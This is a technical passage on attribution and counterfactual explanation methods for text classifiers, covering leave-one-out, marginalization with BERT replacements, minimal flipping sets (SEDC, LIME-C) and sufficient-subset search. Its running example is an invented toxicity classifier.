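*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that BERT supplied the replacements both for the winning method and for the test it won. The comparison had also left out plain deletion. Pham, Bui and colleagues reproduced the original result, added deletion, and compared the methods using six metrics and three datasets, though they did not use every metric on every dataset. The datasets were film reviews (SST), sentence pairs that may agree with or contradict each other (e-SNLI), and questions about paragraphs of roughly 300 tokens (MultiRC).

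The first two metrics were the areas under two deletion curves, one made by deleting the top-ranked tokens and the other by replacing them with tokens predicted by BERT. Lower is again better.

| Dataset | What the test does to top-ranked tokens | Leave-one-out with deletion | Marginalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletes them | 0.4241 | 0.4732 |
| Film reviews | Replaces them using BERT | 0.5065 | 0.4922 |
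| Sentence pairs | Deletes them | 0.2506 | 0.3912 |
| Sentence pairs | Replaces them using BERT | 0.3328 | 0.2816 |

Each method wins when the test alters the text in the same way the method does. The pattern on film reviews was the same when RoBERTa supplied the replacement words. This bias arises because leave-one-out with deletion gives the top rank to the token whose deletion lowers the output most, and the test then begins by deleting that token. Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle.

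They therefore gave more weight to four other metrics. Two were versions of ROAR, in which they deleted the top-ranked tokens from the film reviews, or replaced them using BERT, and trained five new classifiers on the result. A larger fall in accuracy is better. With 10 per cent of tokens deleted, accuracy fell from 92.62 per cent to 74.59 per cent for leave-one-out and 76.22 per cent for marginalization, compared with 89.22 per cent when random tokens were deleted. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant (p = 0.037). It was not significant in the other five comparisons, which removed more tokens or used BERT's replacements, and marginalization was slightly ahead in two of them. One p-value of this size among six comparisons would not be surprising even if the methods were equally good, so they look roughly tied here.

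The fifth metric was agreement with words that people had highlighted. Deletion overlapped more with the highlights on all three datasets, scoring 0.276 against 0.238 for film reviews and 0.089 against 0.044 for the long paragraphs. But agreement with people tests plausibility, so it is weak evidence of which method is more faithful.

For the last metric, Pham and colleagues replaced the final layer of the classifier with random numbers, which should change an explanation greatly. On film reviews, 71 per cent of the deletion scores changed sign, compared with 62 per cent of the marginalization scores, and the marginalization scores also changed less in size. This is a more serious problem, because a score that stays the same after such a change can't depend much on what the classifier learned.

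### Why predictable words score near zero

Pham and colleagues trace this insensitivity to words that BERT can predict from their context. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", for example, BERT assigns a likelihood of 0.9997 to "hot", 0.988 to "air" and 0.963 to "balloons", given the other words. When marginalization replaces "hot", nearly all the weight in the average therefore goes to "hot" itself. The average is almost the same as the original output, so the score is close to 0 for almost any classifier.

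The formula makes this precise. On the probability scale, the score is

score = Σ p(w) · [f(x) − f(x with w in position i)]

The original word adds nothing to this sum, because its bracket is 0. No other bracket can exceed 1, so the score cannot exceed 1 minus the likelihood of the original word. BERT's best guess was the original word for 49 per cent of tokens in the film reviews, 59 per cent in the sentence pairs and 65 per cent in the long paragraphs. In those cases the original word's average likelihood was between 0.81 and 0.86, which limits the score to about 0.19 or less on average.

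This ceiling is less strict on the log-odds scale that Kim and colleagues use. If a very confident classifier's probability falls from 0.999 to an average of 0.81, its log-odds fall from 6.9 to 1.4, which is still a large score. But for a word as likely as "hot", the log-odds can fall by at most about 0.26 from the same starting point.

Marginalization could badly mislead a moderator. Suppose the example sentence were "My gay neighbour is a blithering idiot", and the invented classifier again gives it a probability of 0.924. Deleting "idiot" lowers this to 0.378 and changes the label, so deletion gives the word a score of 0.55. But hardly any other word follows "blithering". If a language model gives "idiot" a likelihood of 0.98 and the alternatives are harmless, marginalization gives the only insult in the sentence a score of 0.01.

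The 0.01 correctly measures how much "idiot" adds to what one could have guessed from the other words, but not how much the classifier relied on the word. Pham and colleagues note that leaving the original word out of the average to fix this would make the text unrealistic again, because the remaining candidates would be so unlikely. They suggest that marginalization may be more useful for whole phrases. Erasing "blithering idiot" as a unit, for instance, would also remove the word that makes "idiot" easy to guess.

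### One word or many

Pham and colleagues also measured how much accuracy falls when words go missing. The figures are in percentage points.

| Change to the text | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Long paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One token replaced using BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| About half the tokens deleted | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

Removing a single word barely affects accuracy, and filling the gap with a realistic word makes little difference. But accuracy is a coarse measure. In the comma example, the classifier still labels the review positive, so the change would not show up in this table, even though the comma gets a score it shouldn't have. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of small deletion scores for words that seem unimportant.

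Realistic replacements matter more when a method removes many words at once. LIME, an explanation method, repeatedly erases about half of a text at random and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs. Pham and colleagues filled the gaps with BERT's best guesses, and LIME's rankings improved in every version of ROAR they tried. After they deleted the top-ranked 30 per cent of tokens and retrained, accuracy was 70.8 per cent with the filled-in version and 77.5 per cent with ordinary LIME (lower is better). The filled-in version did not agree better with people's highlights. Deletion is still a reasonable default for leave-one-out, which removes only one word at a time.

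### Replacements in large language models

Researchers have not settled on a standard replacement for newer models. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which evaluates attributions for models that reason about images and text, still replaces words in the question with padding. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) rejects zero and average values because they can add artificial information. It uses a mask token instead, claiming that this avoids out-of-distribution effects. That claim is doubtful because most large language models are trained to predict the next token, not to fill in masks. Madsen and colleagues say that their masked training relies on the partial support for masks that models like RoBERTa already have, and that it doesn't carry over directly to such models. They suggest that it may be enough to tell an instruction-following model in the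 prompt that some of the text is redacted.

The choice of replacement seems to matter less when a language model has been trained to classify text than when it has only been prompted to. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared two versions of the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma, one trained on the classification task and one only prompted for a label. They ranked several attribution methods by how few words they had to replace to change the label, and repeated this with different replacements. For the trained version, the rankings largely agreed. For the prompted version, they agreed only when another language model had filled the gaps with fluent text, while deletion, unknown tokens, mask tokens and attention masks led to conflicting rankings. Far more of the texts with gaps also registered as abnormal for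 the prompted version. They replaced between 10 and 50 per cent of the tokens, so their result fits the earlier finding that realism matters when many words are missing.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) report in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that placeholders can push a model's predictions towards particular labels, and that the push tends to grow with the share of the input that is missing. In their clearest example, covering irrelevant areas of a brain scan made a classifier answer "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. They also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical exam questions, replacing the missing words with a placeholder. Using a different replacement, which for text meant deleting the words, gave inconsistent results across their datasets.

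They correct the outputs afterwards. They fit a linear formula that adjusts the model's raw scores for texts with gaps, so that its predictions match those for the full texts as closely as possible. This takes little compute and often reduced the bias more than retraining did. But it assumes that random gaps should not change the prediction, which is questionable when up to nine tenths of the words are missing, including some that were evidence for it. It would also do little for leave-one-out on a classifier with a single log-odds output, like the invented one. Every altered text has one gap and gets the same correction, so the ranking of the words stays the same.

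Another approach makes the erasure random. It scales the attribution scores to lie between 0 and 1, keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, and sets the embeddings of the other tokens to zero. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can look more faithful in such tests just because its higher average score leaves the model more text to work with. A method whose scores average 0.8 keeps about 80 per cent of the words, while one whose scores average 0.3 keeps about 30 per cent. Before comparing methods, they raise each method's scores to a power that makes the averages equal. This makes the comparison fairer, but each altered text still contains zero vectors, so the original objection to them remains.

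Marginalization has also returned in a form that needs no second model. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the language model's own probabilities to decide which tokens could have stood in a given position. Such a model predicts each token from the ones before it, but a plausible replacement also has to fit the text that follows. Bayes' rule combines the two requirements:

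p(w | text before and after) ∝ p(w | text before) · p(text after | text before, w)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total over all tokens makes the results sum to 1. Shilpika and colleagues then compare the probability of the model's response given the full prompt with the response's average probability over the possible replacements. They tried this on seven prompts and eight fairly small models, with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

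As Pham and colleagues would have predicted, the scores near zero fell mostly on tokens that the rest of the prompt already implied. But Shilpika and colleagues also report the entropy at each position, which measures how widely the model spreads its guesses. If the entropy is low, the token was predictable from its context, so a score near zero doesn't show whether it mattered. A score near zero with high entropy means that many other tokens could have stood there and the response would have been about as likely on average. In the sentence about the blithering idiot, a moderator who saw the low entropy at "idiot" would at least know not to read its score of 0.01 as a sign that the classifier had ignored the word.

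## Which words must go before the prediction changes?

Someone whose post a filter has blocked may not care how many points each word added. They want to know which words would have to go for the post to get through. A flipping set answers this, and a small one is easier to act on than a large one. Li and colleagues write the task as

minimise |D| such that label(x without D) ≠ label(x)

where D is a set of words from the text x and |D| is the number of words in it. For the example sentence, the answer is "stupid" and "idiot", since either insult alone keeps the label.

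### Trying every combination

The obvious method is to delete each word alone, then each pair, then each group of three, and so on until the label changes. The example sentence needs at most 28 trials. In *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) tried this on a model that predicts people's gender from the films they have watched. One user had watched 34 films, and the smallest set whose removal changed the prediction contained six. There are nearly 1.7 million combinations of one to six films, and the search took 117 minutes. For a user with 151 films, the program ran out of memory after the fourth round.

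*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that finding the smallest change that flips a prediction is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, so no algorithm can be fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that for explanations of single predictions, no efficient method can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest size. According to Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, the main exceptions are decision trees, decision diagrams and monotonic classifiers, in which a feature can push the output in only one direction. These are worst-case results, so they don't establish how hard the problem is for an ordinary comment or review.

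Most methods therefore aim for an irreducible set instead of a minimum one. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020), which applies the idea to segments of a picture, puts the definition of Martens and Provost into two conditions:

label(x without E) ≠ label(x)

label(x without E′) = label(x) for every smaller set E′ contained in E

A set can meet both conditions without being the smallest. Suppose a platform applied the label "toxic" only above a probability of 0.8. Deleting "gay" would remove the label, since it lowers the probability to 0.731. Deleting both "stupid" and "idiot" would also remove it, but deleting only one of them would not, so the two insults would form an irreducible set twice the size of the minimum.

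### Best-first search

Martens and Provost's algorithm, SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification), needs a classifier that gives a score as well as a label. It works as follows.

1. Delete each word on its own and record the new score. Any word whose deletion changes the label is a flipping set.
2. Look at all the sets tried so far that did not change the label, and pick the one that moved the score furthest towards another label.
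3. Add each remaining word of the text to that set, one at a time, and test the resulting sets.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

SEDC skips any set of words that contains a smaller set already found to change the label. If deleting "hate" and "furious" changes the label, SEDC doesn't test those two together with "never". Step 2 considers every set tried so far, so the search can also leave an unpromising branch and return to an earlier one. Plain greedy erasure can't, because it never reconsiders a deletion.

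A search that never backtracks needs about s × m runs of the classifier to find a set of s words in a text with m different words, regardless of vocabulary size. But the number of runs can grow exponentially if the search keeps backtracking.

SEDC always finds a minimum set if the classifier is linear, meaning that its score is a sum with one term per word. Deleting a word then lowers the score by that word's term, whichever other words are missing, so SEDC deletes the words with the largest terms first. Suppose it must delete k words to change the label. The k − 1 words with the largest terms were not enough, and no other k − 1 words can have a larger total, so no smaller set exists. This also holds if the classifier converts the sum into a probability, because a higher sum always gives a higher probability.

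The film model was linear in this sense. SEDC would have found a six-film set for the first user in 34 + 33 + 32 + 31 + 30 + 29 = 189 runs, so the two-hour search was unnecessary for that model.

### Stuck on a plateau

If each insult added its own 3 points, the invented classifier would be linear and the full sentence would have log-odds of 5.5. SEDC would delete one insult (2.5) and then the other (−0.5), which would change the label. With the "max", however, only deleting "gay" has any effect in the first round, which amounts to leave-one-out. The search therefore starts with the one influential word that does not belong in the answer.

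In the second round, every deletion leaves the probability at 0.731. On a plateau like this, the scores can't be used to choose the next word to delete. If greedy erasure breaks ties at random, it has a one in three chance of choosing an insult. The other insult is then the only word whose deletion changes the output, and the search ends with three words deleted, "gay", "stupid" and "idiot". Otherwise, it first deletes one or more of the four words that have no effect. Random tie-breaking deletes 4.3 words on average, while always choosing the leftmost tied word deletes the whole sentence.

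Martens and Provost easily repair much of this damage with a check that puts words from the finished set back into the text and leaves them there if the label stays changed. With "gay" back in the sentence, the probability is 0.378, so "gay" can stay. Putting back either insult raises the probability to 0.924, so both must be removed again. These three extra runs reduce the set to the true minimum. The check would also work on the unlucky path that deleted all seven words, because this sentence has only one irreducible flipping set.

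Putting words back one at a time is enough for a monotonic classifier such as the invented one. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) proves that for such classifiers a single pass over the features, with two runs for each, gives an irreducible set. This is not guaranteed for most neural networks. Two words can cancel out, as in a double negative, so that putting back either one restores the old label but putting back both does not. A thorough check therefore also has to try combinations, which brings back some of the original computation.

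Even a thorough check can't find a smaller set made of different words. Martens and Provost searched for such sets by swapping two words of a set for one new word, three for two, and so on. The search took up to two hours per set and shortened fewer than 1 per cent of the sets, each by a single word, so they left it out of their method. They also never found a set that needed the put-back check, which suggests that in their classifiers one word rarely made up for the removal of another as completely as each of the two insults does.

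The minimum set also has a weakness, because it leaves out "gay", the only word that leave-one-out identifies. It is still the better answer for a user who wants to know what to delete, but a moderator who checks the classifier for bias by reading minimum flipping sets would see nothing wrong here.

### Explaining blocked web pages

In their case study on advertising, Martens and Provost used 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, and a vocabulary of 73,730 words. They trained two support vector machines, a common type of classifier at the time. The linear one classified 96.2 per cent of the test pages correctly, and the nonlinear one 93.3 per cent.

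| | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with a flipping set of at most 30 words | 84% | 82% |
| Average size of the smallest set found | 15.1 words | 11.1 words |
| Average time to find the first set | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |

The nonlinear classifier took longer mainly because each run was slower, not because the search turned back more often.

Fifteen words is a lot to show a website owner, but a general list of suspicious words would have been far longer. Such a list needed more than 2,000 of the words with the largest weights to build flipping sets for even half of a sample of 100 pages. Pages differ too much for a short list to work. One page, for example, had flipping sets made up entirely of Spanish words.

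Some pages had no flipping set of 30 words or fewer because they contained so much evidence of adult content. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) helps explain this. It proves that every flipping set must include at least one word from any group of words that guarantees the label whatever happens to the rest of the text. A comment with ten insults, each of which guarantees the label on its own, therefore has no flipping set with fewer than ten words.

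The sets were most useful for finding errors. The classifier wrongly classified one page as adult content, and deleting "searches" and "airline" corrected the error. For another such page, apparently about investments, the set included "fund" and "investments". The most similar page in the training data shared 44 of its 57 words and was labelled as adult, so a developer would know which training label to check. In other apparent errors, the set was full of words like "hardcore" and "nudity", and the classifier was probably right and the human label wrong. The classifier missed one adult page because it treated "watch" and "bikini" as evidence against adult content.

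Martens and Provost also found that pages wrongly classified as adult were easier to explain than those classified correctly. They identified sets of words whose removal changed the prediction for 90 per cent of the wrongly classified pages, with an average of 9 words per set, and for 76 per cent of the others, with an average of 15. This helps because people are most likely to ask about errors.

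Sets were much smaller for 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 posts from online discussion groups. In an appendix, Martens and Provost report that sets averaged two or three words, and that finding the first one took under a tenth of a second for a linear classifier. The word "atheist" alone put a post about organ donation from a medical group in the wrong category. For some other misclassified posts, the set was a fragment such as "umd", probably part of a university's email address, because the classifier had learned who tended to post in a group rather than the group's topic.

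This shows that the sets can be informative to people who build classifiers, but Martens and Provost did not test whether seeing the sets helped managers or customers understand the decisions.

### Deleting down a ranked list

One can also get a flipping set without a search by ranking the words with any attribution method, then deleting the top word, the top two, the top three and so on until the label changes. Ramon and colleagues did this with rankings from LIME and from SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, and called the results LIME-C and SHAP-C. LIME and SHAP both fit their weights to altered versions of the text, and each used 5,000 versions in this study.

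Such a ranking can cross a plateau because some of the altered texts already lack one of the redundant words. In the example, the exact Shapley values for the probability are 0.295 for each insult and 0.215 for "gay". Deleting words in that order changes the label after two deletions, without a put-back check.

Ramon and colleagues compared LIME-C and SHAP-C with SEDC on 13 datasets, ten of behaviour, such as films watched or pages liked on Facebook, and three of text. They accepted sets of up to 30 features and limited SEDC to 50 rounds. On linear models, each method found a set in 97 to 99 per cent of cases on average. On nonlinear models, the averages were 88.5 per cent for SEDC, 91.8 for LIME-C and 89.3 for SHAP-C.

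Many of SEDC's failures came from plateaus in some of the nonlinear models, where deleting any single feature left the score unchanged. SEDC then chose a feature at random, sometimes several times in a row, and ran out of rounds. On the Facebook data it found sets for 70 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent for LIME-C. On a fraud dataset where positive cases were extremely rare, SHAP-C estimated all weights as zero for cases with more than 12 features, so it had no ranking to follow. Raising the number of altered versions from 5,000 to 7,000 largely solved this.

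All three methods found sets for every tweet and for at least 98.9 per cent of the newsgroup posts, so the gap in coverage did not come from the text datasets. The medians for nonlinear classifiers on text were as follows.

| Dataset | Different words per text (average) | Words deleted by SEDC, LIME-C or SHAP-C | Words deleted at random | Seconds: SEDC | Seconds: LIME-C | Seconds: SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
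| Tweets about airlines | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.35 | 0.13 |
| Tweets sorted by topic | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 63 | 1 | 8 | 0.09 | 2.16 | 2.53 |

The random baseline tried words in random order and kept the deletions that lowered the score. It did nearly as well as the three methods on tweets, where there are few words to choose from, but much worse on the longer newsgroup posts. With a linear classifier on those posts, the median number of words removed was 2 for all three methods and 11 for the random baseline.

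Ramon and colleagues recommend LIME-C because its coverage and speed varied little between datasets. Across all the data, LIME-C and SHAP-C never took more than 9 seconds, while SEDC took up to 212 seconds when it had to delete many features. For text, however, SEDC did better in their own tests, finding sets of the same typical size in a fraction of the time.

SEDC's advantage on text may well carry over to larger models, where each run takes more computation. LIME-C needs 5,000 runs even when deleting a few words is enough to change the prediction. On a review with 120 different words, SEDC would reach that number only after deleting 54 words, if it never had to backtrack. But the classifiers in this comparison ignored word order, and networks that process whole sentences probably have more plateaus.

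### Learning what to delete

Li and colleagues trained a second neural network to choose the words. This network, called the policy, goes through the text and decides for each word whether to delete or keep it, using the classifier's own internal representation of the word. The classifier itself stays fixed. When the policy has finished, it receives a reward:

reward = 1/|D| if the label changes, and 0 if it does not

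In the example, the reward is 1/2 for deleting the two insults, 1/3 for deleting "gay" as well, and 0 for deleting only "gay". Training samples many such sets of decisions and makes those with higher-than-expected rewards more likely.

Li and colleagues also subtract a small penalty γ each time the policy switches between keeping and deleting words within a sentence, which encourages it to delete whole phrases. Deleting "stupid idiot" takes one switch, for a total of 1/2 − γ. Deleting "gay" as well takes three switches, for a total of 1/3 − 3γ.

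The policy can cross a plateau because it is rewarded for a complete set rather than for each deletion. It only has to delete both insults together once during training to learn that this works. But it learns nothing useful from texts where its samples never change the label. The reward also does little to trim large sets. An unnecessary third word lowers the reward by 1/6, but an unnecessary twenty-first word lowers it by only 1/420, so the put-back check would be a sensible addition here too.

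Li and colleagues tested the method on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, drawn from a collection of about 870,000 that averaged 120 words each. The classifiers predicted a rating from 1 to 5 for the hotel's value, rooms, service or location. One was a bidirectional LSTM, and the other was a memory network, which uses attention to weight words and sentences. The policy had to delete more words to change the LSTM's rating than to change the memory network's, and with the LSTM it sometimes deleted passages about other aspects of the hotel. They conclude that the memory network is the better model and easier to interpret.

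The evidence for this is thin. The paper shows the deleted words for only four reviews and reports no average set sizes. A large set could mean that the LSTM spreads its attention over irrelevant passages, or it could mean that the policy trained on it was worse at finding small sets. Neither classifier was very accurate. The LSTM gave the right rating in 30 to 51 per cent of cases, depending on the aspect, and the memory network in 38 to 54 per cent.

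### Flipping sets in large language models

Recent work on language models still uses greedy deletion. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) uses it to shorten the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. At each step it deletes the token whose removal does the least harm, then scores the remaining tokens again. The method aims to preserve the answer rather than change it, but it has the same weakness. The paper acknowledges that it looks only one step ahead and may miss the best set of tokens. Broader searches are left to future work, although SEDC already kept a list of alternatives in 2014.

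*J-Miner* (2026) repeats the comparison with random deletion on Qwen3.5, a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters, trained for six two-way classification tasks. It approximates the classifier with a short set of rules, uses the rules to find the words that should matter most, and deletes those words. Deleting them moved the output in the predicted direction 7 to 21 percentage points more often, depending on the task, than deleting the same number of random words. The test measures only whether the output moves in that direction, which is easier to achieve than changing the label.

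Small flipping sets can be hard to understand. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) deleted single tokens from questions about cause and effect. Some deletions made a model's accuracy collapse completely, even though a person could have answered without many of the tokens that mattered. The important tokens also differed between nearly identical questions. For such a model, a one-word flipping set may be correct for one text, but a developer may learn almost nothing from it about the next. The set may also partly reflect how the model reacts to a sentence with a word missing.

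Another approach is to predict the effect of a deletion without testing it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains a model to predict whether removing certain tokens would change another model's answer, and what the new answer would be. If these predictions were accurate enough, a search that had reached a plateau could use them to pick the most promising pairs of words, then delete those pairs to check whether the label changes.

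## Which few words are enough to keep the prediction?

A sufficient set is a few words that are only just enough to keep the label, such as "idiot" in the example sentence. Finding one is the opposite of looking for a flipping set, because it means erasing the words that matter least until only those few remain.

### Sufficient input subsets

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds such sets for any classifier with a numerical output. The algorithm needs a stopping threshold, here 0.5, and works as follows.

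1. Erase each token on its own, record the output, and put the token back. Then permanently erase the token whose absence leaves the output highest. Repeat with the remaining tokens until none are left.
2. Starting from the empty text, put the tokens back in reverse order, beginning with the last one erased. Stop as soon as the output reaches the threshold. The tokens now in place are a sufficient set.
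3. Erase that set from the original text. If the output for the rest still reaches the threshold, go back to step 1 with the rest. Otherwise, stop.

If the algorithm always erases the leftmost of several tied words, its first pass through the example sentence goes like this.

| Erased | Left in the text | Probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| "my", "neighbour", "is", "a" | gay stupid idiot | 0.924 |
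| "stupid" | gay idiot | 0.924 |
| "gay" | idiot | 0.731 |
| "idiot" | nothing | 0.119 |

The algorithm erased "idiot" last, so it puts that word back first. "Idiot" alone gives a probability of 0.731, which is enough to keep the prediction. Without it, "My gay neighbour is a stupid" still has a probability of 0.924, so the algorithm makes a second pass and finds that "stupid" alone is also enough. The remaining five words reach only 0.378, which is too low, so the algorithm stops with two separate sets, "idiot" and "stupid".

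Leave-one-out scores both insults 0, and a greedy search for a flipping set starts by deleting "gay". Backward selection avoids both mistakes. When words tie because none of them affects the output on its own, it can safely erase any of them, and once it has erased one insult, the other is needed to keep the prediction. But the words it keeps, like the minimum flipping set, don't include "gay", so they don't help a moderator looking for bias.

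One could also build a set by starting from an empty text and repeatedly adding the word that raises the output most. But if the "max" were replaced with a "min", neither insult would have any effect alone, so this search would begin with "gay". Backward selection considers erasing "gay" while both insults are still in the text, so it correctly returns "stupid" and "idiot" as one set.

The first step has to continue until the text is empty, even after the output falls below the threshold, because the output may rise again. In "It would not be untrue to call this film great", erasing "not" could turn a positive prediction negative, and erasing "untrue" could turn it back. A search that stopped at the first drop would keep all three words even though "great" alone was enough. Carter and colleagues show this with an image of a handwritten 9, where stopping early left far more pixels than the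 classifier needed.

### Two guarantees and their price

The algorithm guarantees that no single token can be dropped from any of its sets without the output falling below the threshold. Rebuilding stops at the first set that reaches the threshold, so the set one token smaller was not enough. Backward selection had produced that smaller set by erasing the token whose loss lowered the output least, so dropping any other token instead would leave the output at least as low.

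After backward selection, dropping two more tokens together might still keep the prediction, if the search never tried that combination. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls a sufficient set subset-minimal only if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. Backward selection doesn't guarantee a subset-minimal set or the smallest possible sufficient set.

Suppose "silly" and "fool" add 3.5 points to the log-odds together but nothing separately, "idiot" adds 3, and only the larger amount counts when all three words appear. Erasing "idiot" would then leave the log-odds unchanged, while erasing either of the other words would lower them by half a point. The procedure would therefore remove "idiot" early and return "silly" and "fool" as the first set. "Idiot" alone would also be enough to keep the prediction, but the procedure would find it only on the second pass.

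The other guarantee is that erasing all the sets together brings the output below the threshold, unless they cover the whole text. If the threshold is the classifier's cut-off, their union is therefore a flipping set, and in the example it is the minimum one. Carter and colleagues conclude that the words responsible for the decision must lie in these sets. That is reasonable for the label but not for the probability, since "gay" is in none of the sets and contributed 1.5 points to the log-odds.

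The method returns no set of words if an empty text already reaches the threshold. The invented classifier gives an empty text a probability of 0.881 for "not toxic", so the method returns no set for a harmless post, which is sensible because no particular word made the post harmless.

One pass over p tokens takes p + (p − 1) + … + 1 = p(p + 1)/2 runs of the classifier, so finding k sets takes on the order of p²k runs. The example needs 28 runs for the first pass and 21 for the second. A 120-word review needs 7,260 runs for its first set, though a computer can process all the candidates in a round at once. For large images, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) instead ranks the pixels by gradient and masks many per round. This is much faster and still finds sufficient sets, but they may be larger.

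### What makes a beer smell good

The main test on text in the 2019 paper used an LSTM trained on 70,000 beer reviews to predict the reviewer's aroma rating on a scale from 0 to 1. Carter and colleagues looked for words that kept the prediction at 0.85 or above when they replaced all the other words with the average embedding. They chose this replacement because zero vectors, padding and plain deletion changed the predictions more.

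For comparison, they ranked the words by LIME, by integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one) and by single-word perturbation (another name for leave-one-out). They then put words back from the top of each ranking until the prediction reached 0.85.

| Ranking | Median share of the review needed | Largest share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 3.9% | 17.3% |
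| Single-word perturbation | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

When they cut the other methods' sets to the length of their own, the predictions often fell well short of 0.85.

Backward selection has an advantage here because it picks words by the same quantity that the test measures. Integrated gradients had a disadvantage because the researchers added up absolute values, so a word that counted strongly against a good aroma could rank as high as one that counted for it. In a 120-word review, these medians come to about five words for backward selection and six for leave-one-out, but leave-one-out takes 121 runs instead of 7,260. For reviews like these, saving about one word may not justify the extra runs.

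People had marked the sentences about aroma in some of the reviews, but keeping only those sentences often changed the prediction. For one brown ale, the prediction fell from 0.928 to 0.624, so the LSTM was using parts of the review that a person would consider irrelevant to aroma.

Grouping similar sets of words from many reviews shows how the model behaves overall. "Creme brulee" and "grapefruit mango pineapple" were each enough for the model to predict a good aroma, and "vomit" was enough for a bad one. Carter and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which detects short word patterns, and it was about as accurate as the LSTM. "Delicious" alone was enough for this network in 56 cases and never for the LSTM, while sets such as "complex aroma" came mostly from the LSTM. The convolutional network was apparently worse at separating praise for the smell from praise for the beer as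 a whole, a difference that comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed.

### Down to one word

Feng and colleagues had published a similar search in 2018, but they used it to look for faults in models. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word and stops just before the predicted label changes, without using a probability threshold. To leave as few words as possible, they also used beam search, which explores as many as five promising deletions at each step instead of one.

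They chose three tasks in which a model processes a short text together with something else, and shortened only that text. The short text is a question about a paragraph in SQuAD and a question about a picture in VQA. In SNLI, it is a sentence that may follow from another sentence, contradict it, or do neither.

The texts shrank to an average of 2.3 words for SQuAD, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose on VQA. In one SQuAD example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still gave the same correct answer from the paragraph, Tesla's Colorado Springs experiments, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

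Feng and colleagues tested whether people could do the same, using 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the original versions and another answered the reduced ones. The reduction method guaranteed that the model gave the same answers to both versions. The last column gives the results after a remedy described below. The SQuAD scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and the others are percentages correct.

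| Task | People, original | People, reduced | People, reduced after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

When workers had to choose between a reduced text and an equally short one made by deleting words at random, they picked the reduced text 42 to 62 per cent of the time, so it mostly looked random to them.

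The drop in accuracy varied by label. Accuracy on entailment examples fell to 27.7 per cent, which is worse than guessing among three labels, but accuracy on neutral examples barely changed. People may have answered "neutral" when they had too little information, which would produce both results. Accuracy on contradictions stayed fairly high, at 60.6 per cent, so some of those fragments must have kept a clue that people could use.

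### Overconfidence and shifting rankings

Feng and colleagues give overconfidence as one explanation. Training rewards a model for being sure of the right label on whole texts but doesn't teach it to be unsure about fragments. In one example, a paragraph says where two American football teams trained, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed is "Broncos". Without it, nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stays near 0.9 until little more than "Where did practice Super?" is left. Stopping training sooner did not help, since earlier saved versions of the SQuAD model gave similar results.

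Their other explanation is that importance rankings are unstable, as the QuickBooks question showed. Each deletion is based on the ranking at that step, so the words left at the end may not be the ones that leave-one-out ranks highest in the original text.

The remedy is to train the model further so that it becomes unsure about fragments. The training maximises

Σ log f(y | x) + λ · Σ H(f(· | x̃))

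The left-hand sum runs over ordinary texts x with their correct labels y. In the other sum, x̃ is a reduced text and H is the entropy of the model's output, which is largest when all labels are equally likely. λ sets the balance between the two sums. After training, accuracy on ordinary texts stayed within a percentage point of its previous value, while the average length of the reduced texts rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words for SQuAD, from 1.5 to 2.2 for SNLI and from 2.3 to 2.9 for VQA. One question that had been reduced to "Did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?" Training on randomly shortened texts had no such effect. People understood most of the new fragments better than the old ones, but still did much worse than on full questions.

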